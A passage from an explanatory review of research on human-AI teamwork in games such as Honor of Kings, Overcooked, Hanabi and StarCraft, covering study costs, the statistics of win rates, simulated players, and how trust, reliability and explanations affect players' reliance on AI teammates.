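The smaller number is more likely, because the 2024 paper uses almost the same sentence, and in its appendix Gao and colleagues describe a cycle of playing and rating that each participant repeated 20 times in total. But the 2023 results don't fit either number exactly. Teams of three experts won 3% of their games with random agents. If the smaller number is right, they played about 17 such games, and a single win would be 6%. If the larger number is right, they played 50, and 3% would be 1.5 wins.

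Training the agents took far more resources than testing them. The executor trained for 48 hours on 560 GPUs, the chips that do most of the work in training neural networks, and the selector for 24 hours on 680:

48 × 560 + 24 × 680 = 43,200 GPU-hours

The two stages also used about 4.7 million CPU-hours. At any price above about eight cents per GPU-hour, the GPUs alone would have cost more than the players. These figures exclude the earlier training of WuKong, from which the executor started.

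Other studies were also cheap. The totals below cover only the participants whose data the researchers analysed, and leave out staff time.

| Study | Game | Participants | Games each | Pay each | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 | Honor of Kings | 30 | 20 | $5 a game, plus $2 a win | $3,000–$4,200 |
| Li and colleagues | Overcooked | 130 | 10 | 50–75 yuan | 6,500–9,750 yuan |
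| Siu and colleagues | Hanabi | 241 | 8 | $5–$30 | $1,205–$7,230 |
| Sheng and Paleja | Overcooked | 30 | 9 | $10 | $300 |

Human testing becomes expensive when researchers have to repeat it. In the simulated part of the 2024 study, three kinds of agent played 10,000 games each. With paid players, those 30,000 games would have cost $150,000 to $210,000 and taken 5,000 to 10,000 hours. In other experiments, the researchers trained and tested agents with different values of α, the weight on the human's goals, and each version would have needed its own human games.

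The study also depended on the game's provider, which authorised the tests, found the players and supplied the accounts and match statistics. A university with $4,000 to spend could not repeat the study without the same permission. Anyone can set up a study in Overcooked, and Li and colleagues have published a platform for doing so. This difference in access is probably one reason so much of the evidence about human-AI teams comes from simpler games.

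### What the win rates can establish

Expert players won 54% of games with selector agents and 42% with silent ones. The standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces in this gap, is

√[(0.54 × 0.46 + 0.42 × 0.58) / n]

where n is the number of games with each kind of agent. On the smaller reading, n is 100 and the standard error is 7.0 percentage points, so the gap of 12 points is 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 11. On the larger reading, n is 300, the gap is 3.0 standard errors, and the chance falls to about one in 300. Whether the result for experts is convincing therefore depends on an ambiguous sentence.

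Ordinary players won 37% of games with selector agents and 23% with silent ones, a difference of 2.2 standard errors with 100 games for each type of agent. Averaged over ordinary players and experts, the gap is 13 points, or 2.7 standard errors. Even 2.2 standard errors supports the selector agents' advantage fairly well, though the experts' results alone would not establish it.

These calculations treat every game as independent, but 15 people played all the experts' games. Some may suit the selector agents much better than others do, for example because they signal more often. If the true benefit varies between players with a standard deviation of s, and there are K players, the standard error becomes

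√[s²/K + (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.42 × 0.58)/n]

Suppose s is 15 percentage points, an invented figure. With 15 players, this lowers the gap from 1.7 to 1.5 standard errors if n is 100, and from 3.0 to 2.1 if n is 300. Extra games with the same players shrink only the second term, while recruiting more players shrinks both. Tripling the games per player therefore reduces the standard error less than tripling the number of players, though it costs the same in pay.

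*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a study of AI opponents, has the same weakness. It reports 90 games against each of three programs, all played by 15 participants. One program won 25.6% of its games and another won 13.3%. The gap is 2.1 standard errors if the games are independent, but a few unusual players could account for it.

A safer method is to compare the same person's results under different agents, as Sheng and Paleja did. In one kitchen, ten people who each played alone with an AI averaged 251 points with the researchers' new agent and 174 with an agent from an earlier method called GAMMA. The corrected p-value was 0.0039, the lowest their test could give for ten people and two comparisons, so all ten must have scored higher with the new agent. Ten people can be enough when the effect is large and consistent. Gao and colleagues published only group totals, so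 nobody else can run this test on their data.

In the 2023 study, ordinary players clearly preferred the selector agents to the silent ones, whatever the true difference in wins. Their ratings are much stronger evidence than the win rates. They gave the selector agents an average of 4.3 out of 5 overall and the silent agents 2.7, with variances of about 0.4. Even if each of the 15 players had given only one rating per agent, the gap would be nearly seven standard errors.

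Detecting small differences takes many more games. For an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 270 independent games with each agent. For a five-point gap, roughly how much the helpful agent in the 2024 study seemed to hurt its team, they need about 1,570 with each. At 15 minutes and $6 a game, that larger comparison of two agents would take 785 hours and almost $19,000. The simulated comparison, with 10,000 games per agent, had a standard error of about 0.7 points.

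### Matches between agents

The cheapest substitute for human players is to have agents play with each other. In the 2023 Honor of Kings study, this ranked the agents in the same order as tests with a human on the team. Teams of selector agents won most often and teams of random agents least often. But these agents differed so much that almost any sensible test would have ranked them correctly. The agents that always followed the nearest call were closer competitors to the selector agents, but the study never tested them with people.

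In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues found much worse agreement between results with AI partners and results with people. They had each agent in a large collection play 125 games with every other agent, then invited people to play with eight of them. The two that scored best with unfamiliar agents were trained with Other-Play and Any-Play, methods designed to produce flexible partners, but people gave both low ratings for teamwork. Without the agent that moved at random, the correlation between an agent's average score with unfamiliar agents and its human ratings was only 0.05.

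The main weakness of using agent-only matches to test how an agent handles instructions is that agents make unusually good calls. The calls in the Honor of Kings tests came from a network trained on the top 1% of players. An agent never signals the wrong place by accident, repeats a call because nobody answered, or asks for something its teammate cannot do. Agent-only matches are useful for rejecting an agent that badly hurts its own team by following every call, but they cannot show how it handles calls from a struggling player.

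### Programs that imitate players

The human model in the 2024 Honor of Kings study correctly predicted the direction of every main result, including the gains on all four personal goals and the slight fall in wins.

However, the model represented only one kind of player, because its developers had trained it to the level of the top 1%. In the human tests, each person played with four WuKong agents against a team of four WuKong agents and the model, so a player as good as the model should have won half the games. Experts won 52% of their games, but ordinary players won 34%, far too few to be due to chance. A researcher who relied on the model would have overestimated how often ordinary players win.

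The study also did not test the model's most striking prediction with people. The simpler helpful agent, which followed the model around, lost so often in simulation that Gao and colleagues never paired it with human players. This was a sensible way to spare players a bad teammate, but nobody knows whether the agent would have followed them around too, or whether they would have sent it away by moving somewhere else.

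In Overcooked, tests with a model of a human player gave the wrong result in one kitchen out of five. Li and colleagues' agent, COLE, scored higher with the model than every earlier agent in all five kitchens. With real people, it was best in three, about level with most of the others in the simplest one, and slightly behind an agent called MEP in a ring-shaped kitchen. MEP always walked around the ring anticlockwise. People noticed this and kept out of its way, but the human model could not adapt as they did. COLE varied its route and collided more often.

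The same thing would happen with instructions. A player whose agent ignores "defend the base" may try "stay here" instead, or give up on orders and use map signals. A model trained on recordings of people commanding other people would keep giving the orders that worked on people. Testing with this model might therefore underrate an agent that understands only a few commands but responds to those reliably, because real players could learn which ones to use.

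### Predicting which partners people will like

Siu and colleagues wanted to find measurements of an agent's behaviour that predict what people will think of it, so that developers could train agents to be liked without asking people at every step. They calculated 11 measures, one of which needed human games, and compared them with a teamwork rating that combined six questions about trust, predictability, mutual understanding and similar qualities. These are some of the correlations, again leaving out the agent that moved at random:

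| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How strongly one player's action is linked to the partner's next action | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with agents from the same training method | 0.23 |
| Score with human partners | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unfamiliar agents | 0.05 |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.20 |

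The best measure accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings (0.33²). Siu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is likely to work as a general reward for training cooperative agents. They also stress that the team's score predicted the ratings weakly, though it did about as well as most of the other measures.

Although 241 people took part, these correlations are less certain than they look, because they cover only seven agents besides the random one, and each agent has a single value for each measure. One unusually likeable agent could change several correlations at once. Adding the random agent moved the correlation for variety from 0.30 to −0.09. However, people disagree about the same agent, which lowers every correlation, so a measure might rank the agents better than these figures suggest.

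The paper's most dramatic estimate is that discarding playable cards 1% more often lowers the rating by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because none of the seven agents made this mistake more than 0.5% of the time in games with other agents.

None of the measures involves a request, apart from the hints built into Hanabi's rules. Controllability would be an obvious measure to try for an agent that takes orders. Researchers could calculate it for a dozen agents without any players, then ask people how well each agent responded to orders. If the scores agreed with people's answers, developers would have a cheap test of something players care about.

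Siu and colleagues' study also gave participants a button they could press whenever a partner's last move seemed questionable. Unlike ratings at the end of a match, a similar button in a strategy game could mark the moments when a teammate did something other than what the player meant.

### Language models as partners and judges

Sheng and Paleja used GPT-5-mini to play three kinds of partner in Overcooked. The agreeable partner helped others and gave way, the extraverted one took the initiative, and the neurotic one hesitated when it was unsure. These simulated players acted only as partners and gave no ratings. The researchers did not compare them directly with real people, but they tested the same agents with both, so readers can compare the results.

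The new agent's advantage was much larger with simulated partners than with real people. In a kitchen where ingredients have to pass along a chain of players, the new agent scored 107% more than MEP with one simulated partner, but 16% more (251 against 217) with one real person. In the three-player version, the advantage was 76% with simulated partners, but Sheng and Paleja report no significant difference with two real people. The new agent was significantly better in four of the 12 comparisons with people. Real partners may have made up for MEP's weaknesses in ways that the language model did not.

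The simulated partners also never spoke. At each step they chose one of six basic actions, and the researchers forbade the human players to talk. The experiment tests whether an agent can fit in with different temperaments, but not whether it can follow their spoken orders. A neurotic player's orders might differ from an extravert's as much as their movements do. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, so researchers could later compare real and simulated temperaments.

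A language model standing in for a human player has to do more than write like one. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes a communication game in which people played with either another person or GPT-5. When told to write short descriptions and shorten them as the game went on, GPT-5 wrote messages about as short as people's. Participants still rated it below human partners on every question, and 59% believed it was human, compared with 84% for real people. Players who have won a few matches together may shorten a whole plan to "same again", but a simulated commander that writes equally short orders may not rely on shared experience in the same way.

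Language models can also do some of the judging. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), language models labelled messages that AI agents had written to teammates, and two people checked a sample of 40. They agreed with the models on 33 (82.5%). Agreement was lowest for messages that shared or asked for information, at four out of seven. In two cases the models gave an agent credit for something it had only hinted at, so the agent passed its test. Each person labelled a different half of the sample, so the check does not show how often two people would have agreed with each other.

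This kind of judge could check whether a teammate's reply answered the player's order. But a teammate can reply "Copy that" and then do something else, so the judge would also need a record of what the units did. Even then, it would have to guess what the player meant.

Researchers could learn more from the human games they have already paid for. If the game can restart from the position in which a player made a call, a program can run a paired test like the one in MicroRTS, once with the call and once without it. A model of human play would have to control the caller's hero, but only for the 20 seconds that a call lasts in Honor of Kings, so it would have little time to diverge from what the person would have done. The test would use real players' calls, including the bad ones, and the players would need to return only to judge whether the agent did what they had wanted.

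## When a player can rely on an AI teammate

Researchers can ask players after a match whether an agent did what they wanted, but players need to know during the match. Someone who calls a teammate to the dragon has to decide whether to start the fight before the teammate gets there.

An AI teammate is reliable if it does what the player asked or says it will not. Trust is the player's willingness to depend on the teammate. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, also discuss calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what the agent can do. A player can trust an agent too little as well as too much.

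An invented example shows why a spoken "no" counts towards reliability. A player calls each of two agents to a fight 100 times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Comes | 73 | 60 |
| Says it will not come | 0 | 35 |
| Stays away without saying so | 27 | 5 |
| Reliability | 73% | 95% |

Suppose a player gains one point for a fight with help and loses two for a fight alone. A player who fights after every call to agent A scores 73 − 2 × 27 = 19 points. Agent B comes less often, but the player can hold back after each "no" and scores 60 − 2 × 5 = 50 points. Reliability alone is not enough, since an agent that declined every call would be 100% reliable but useless.

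### Four ways that trust and reliability come apart

WuKong beat nearly every human team it faced in Honor of Kings, but people who had it as a teammate did not trust it and gave it middling ratings. They could infer little from its strength about whether it would help them in particular.

The later Honor of Kings agent that helped players with personal goals received no signals, yet players rated it about 4 out of 5. A player who has come to depend on its help may call for a retreat and get no response. The MicroRTS command OFFENSE, which had no measurable effect, could similarly mislead players.

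The Honor of Kings agents left about a quarter of experts' calls unanswered, and the caller could not tell a refusal from a delay.

If one player calls for an attack and another for a retreat, the agent can't obey both. Both players can still rely on it if it follows one call and tells the other player it is declining theirs. If it says nothing, the same action may raise one player's trust and lower the other's. A message telling both players about the conflict would let them settle it themselves. The published response rates for Honor of Kings do not separate conflicting calls from others, so they don't show how well agents handle conflicts.

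### Showing the team's plan in StarCraft

*A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems* (Evertsz and Thangarajah, 2020) tested whether people work better with agents when they can see the team's plan. In its StarCraft scenario, the player controls one of four marines and agents control the other three. The marines form a screen around a messenger travelling to a distant base while enemies attack from several directions. A marine can usually beat one attacker but loses to two.

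Sixteen people with a computer science background took part, eight in each group. One group studied diagrams of the team's goals and roles before playing. During the game, they also saw a flow chart of the current plan whenever they had to coordinate with the team. For example, one chart showed the north marine moving to defend the east while the player, as the west marine, moved north-west to fill the gap. The other group had only a written description, with instructions to guard the west side and keep the team in view. If the messenger died, the game restarted just after the point where the player had failed.

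| What the player had to do | Succeeded with diagrams (of 8) | Succeeded without (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in formation | 8 | 7 |
| Leave the eastern attack to others | 7 | 2 |
| Move north-west to fill the gap | 7 | 0 |
| Fight the northern attacker | 7 | 0 |
| Return to formation | 6 | 6 |
| Fight the western attacker while following the team | 6 | 0 |
| Fight the south-eastern attacker | 6 | 0 |

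Evertsz and Thangarajah call the improvement significant but report no statistical test. Still, the largest gaps are hard to attribute to luck. Chance alone would produce a gap of seven to none about one time in 700, and a gap of seven to two about one time in 25.

Whether the diagrams themselves made the difference is less clear. Nobody told the second group to move north-west, so their failure to do so shows only that they lacked the plan. A spoken "west marine, move north-west" might have worked as well. The better evidence is that both groups knew they should leave the eastern attack alone and keep the team in view, yet most people without the diagrams failed to do the first and all of them failed to do the second.

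The players who ran east remembered their orders, but they told the researchers that the attack seemed like a surprise that had made the plan obsolete. Evertsz and Thangarajah believe that the other group could tell from the flow chart that the plan was still in force. A player who gives an order has the reverse problem. A minute after telling an agent to guard the top lane, the player may not know whether it is still following the order. A small label such as "guarding top" could stay on the screen until the agent drops the order.

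The display was easy to provide because the agents followed plans that people had written in advance. A neural network that chooses each action separately has no such plan to display, although the Honor of Kings agent could show the map cell it is heading for. Evertsz and Thangarajah also doubt that anyone with only a few seconds to act would look at a diagram.

### Explaining a learned agent after the match

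Charles River Analytics, an American research company, has worked on explaining agents that learn their behaviour. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents a playable RTS system with an interface for explanations and a way to train users to understand the agent. The abstract lists the system's parts and sample explanations but doesn't mention a test with players.

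XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page from an online toolkit for explainable AI, describes a closely related system. In a custom StarCraft II map, either a human or an AI controls a squad of marines defending a base. A second model uses data from several hundred recorded games to link the AI's actions to facts that people can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. The software then looks for a change in those facts that would have changed the action, and describes it in a sentence. For example, it might say that the AI would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. Players read these sentences in a review after the game.

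The second model was over 99% accurate on games it wasn't trained on, but this doesn't prove that its explanations are right. If large enemy groups usually appeared late in the recorded games, when the squad was also weak, the model could predict a retreat correctly but give the wrong reason. The researchers could test an explanation directly by reloading the same position, adding a third enemy and seeing whether the agent now moved to A3.

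According to Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, explanations helped StarCraft II players understand the agent and achieve higher scores. The article gives no figures, and the company has an interest in promoting its work. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) are more cautious about the same research programme in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They found that people form "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI works and often hold on to them. They also found that many agents that seemed to play well were too brittle for explanations to help much.

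Players would probably benefit most from an explanation when the AI refuses an instruction. A player who hears "I would have come if your health had been above half" knows how to get help next time. The AI may only have time to say "no" during the fight, but it could give the reason in a review afterwards. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, built a review tool for Minecraft that lets people go back over what happened in a session.

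### Good scores without trust in Hanabi

The clearest evidence that people can distrust a successful partner comes from the card game Hanabi rather than a strategy game. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 study, 29 people each played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, which was trained by reinforcement learning to work with unfamiliar partners. The players did not know which was which. Siu and colleagues note in their later Hanabi study that SmartBot's rules include common human conventions.

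Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. At the end of the session, they said they trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Three participants scored higher with Other-Play (57, 68 and 70 out of 75) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35), but all three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Trust ratings after each game did not differ significantly between the two agents. A difference appeared only when people compared the agents directly. Developers who rely on ratings after each match could therefore miss distrust that leads players to choose another teammate.

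The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced were much more negative about Other-Play than the ten novices, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. An experienced player expects a hint to mean something specific and notices when the partner ignores it. After Other-Play failed to act on several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some participants stopped trying to work with it, which made the game less demanding, so a low workload can be a sign that the player has given up.

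Ignoring a hint in Hanabi is close to silently refusing an order, though a hint is not itself an order. Hanabi's rules forbid players from acknowledging a hint, but a strategy game could easily let an AI teammate reply to an instruction.

In an article published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the study's researchers worked, one of them, Ross Allen, predicted that explanations would make people trust the AI even if its decisions stayed the same. If so, explanations could also make people trust an unreliable agent, and questionnaires alone would not reveal this. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops and validates two scales for how people perceive human-AI teams, using data from 409 participants. Measuring reliability also requires a record of what players asked for and what the agent did.

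### The attention an explanation takes

The main objection to explanations during a fast game is that reading them takes time. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested this in Minecraft in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. Thirty people built a house with an AI helper that could gather and craft materials but not build. The screen showed no explanation, a short phrase giving the helper's current decision, or a decision tree with all the rules behind that decision. The helper was the same each time, although the researchers told participants they were playing with three different agents.

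The 13 slower builders finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. The 17 faster builders took longer when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these players could already guess what the helper would do, so the display only distracted them.

Participants rated the helper as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its decision tree, but seeing the tree made teams with faster builders slower. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore choose the wrong display for those builders.

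In a separate experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about the helper. Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of its decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next. So a detailed explanation can be worth studying when nothing else needs attention. During a match, a one-line acknowledgement is better, and experienced players should be able to switch it off. The builders could not send the helper any orders, so the study doesn't show how much attention a player would give to a reply they had asked for.

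### How short a reply can be

A reply takes less attention if it leaves out what the player already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) studied this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with a drone-monitoring task. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing covered either most or only a few of the coming problems.

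One voice assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other shortened an alert when it predicted that the listener would fill in the rest. A listener who already expected trouble with drone 3's battery might hear only "battery low".

This assistant uses a model of how people choose their words, which gives each possible message a score:

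score = log P(listener understands | message) − cost of the message

Suppose a player calls an agent to the dragon. Using invented numbers, the player has a 95% chance of understanding "no", which carries a penalty of 0.2, and a 99% chance of understanding "I can't come to the dragon", which carries a penalty of 1. The scores are log 0.95 − 0.2 = −0.25 and log 0.99 − 1 = −1.01, so "no" is better. If the player has just made three calls, the chance of knowing which one "no" refers to may be only a third. The score for "no" then drops to −1.30, so the longer reply is better.

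Participants responded correctly to 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. They reached a correct answer about half a second sooner with shortened alerts, measured from the start of the alert. However, when an alert could refer to several problems, finding any one of them counted as understanding it. When there were two problems, participants found both 70% of the time.

Overall, people caught 85.8% of problems with the assistant that shortened its alerts and 78.5% with the other. Almost all of the benefit came in scenes where the briefing had covered few problems. The assistants also differed in which problems they announced and when, so the shorter wording may not account for all of the benefit.

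Participants' ratings of trust and competence did not reliably differ between the assistants. People can evidently use a teammate's messages well without trusting it more. But the assistant had an exact record of what each person had read, because the researchers controlled the briefings. An agent in a strategy game would have to infer what the player had noticed, and a wrong inference could make a short reply confusing.

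### Learning what a teammate can do

Players can learn some things about an AI teammate before the match. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of providing this information in an aircraft-search game. The player flew one aircraft and could set the search priorities of a second, AI-controlled one, send it to an exact point, or leave it in an automatic mode. Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 had neither.

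The three groups had almost the same average scores (1,287, 1,295 and 1,275) but used the agent differently. People who had read about it or practised with it were quicker to give it the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which suited its tougher aircraft. The practice group used the automatic mode more in the early rounds. Six people in the other groups said they were reluctant to use this mode because they did not understand it.

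Each method had a drawback. Eight readers needed a round or two before they could use the description, and many became so cautious that they left all the dangerous work to the agent. This kept their scores steady but meant they could not earn the bonus for finishing early. The practice group reported more effort and frustration. Seven participants in the study tried to steer the agent from point to point and neglected their own aircraft, so close control can be a burden even when the agent obeys.

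Most participants found the agent's exact formulas too complicated to use, but its strengths and weaknesses were among the most valuable things to know. Two sentences would be enough to explain the Honor of Kings agent's limits to players: "You can signal where the agent should go, but it chooses what to do there. It may refuse, and it may leave after 20 seconds." Players could then try good and bad calls in a practice match without risking their rank.

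Players may also need guidance during practice. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people in a logistics task worked better with an AI if someone first guided them in using its help than if they learned at their own pace. The guided teams also tended to score higher.

Without such training, players may judge an agent by whether they win. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players made each move jointly with an AI. One partner named a type of piece, the other chose the move, and the human could switch roles every turn. Naming a type of piece is much like giving an order that leaves the details open.

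Average trust was 3.36 out of 6 among winners and 2.44 among the rest, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.117). Winners did report a significantly stronger sense of working as a team. These judgements may also have been partly correct, because the AI always played at the same intermediate level while each opponent matched the human's rating. The AI therefore helped weak players and handicapped the strongest ones.

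Some players tested their partner deliberately. One let the AI name the piece to move in an easy position to see whether it would save a piece under attack. Others drew large conclusions from a few bad moves, and one became convinced the AI was playing badly on purpose. A strategy game could encourage deliberate testing by including a practice position for each command, so that players learn what "defend" does before they need it.

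### Military interest and the limits of transfer

Much of this research has military backing. Evertsz and Thangarajah's work is part of a programme for air-operations training simulations, in which AI agents would replace some of the staff who play wingmen and enemies. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA gave Charles River Analytics a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million, and the company describes a small-unit leader deciding whether to trust an unmanned vehicle. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Explainable AI Capabilities in RTS Games* (2020) points out that RTS games often resemble military command-and-control systems.

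Findings about people probably transfer to real systems better than findings about agents, because real users would also have limited attention and might abandon a plan when surprised. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) found a gap like the one in Hanabi in a simulation of emergency services. Mixed teams of humans and AI scored higher than all-human teams, but their members' sense of shared understanding was 58% lower. The AI teammates could not use the team's chat.

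An agent's own record transfers much less well from games to a battlefield. Even a change of map can expose weaknesses in an agent that seemed dependable, and a battlefield differs from a game far more than one map does from another. Researchers also can't replay a real emergency to check whether an order had an effect, as they can by reloading a game. The case for strict obedience in a single-player RTS depends on a lost match doing little harm, so it doesn't apply to weapons.

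In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory article, Ho Chit Siu warns that experts on a ship might distrust an AI assistant for missile defence, much as experienced Hanabi players distrusted Other-Play. Their distrust could waste a useful system, but it might also be justified. Making them more willing to use the assistant would help only if it did what they asked or alerted them in time that it would not.
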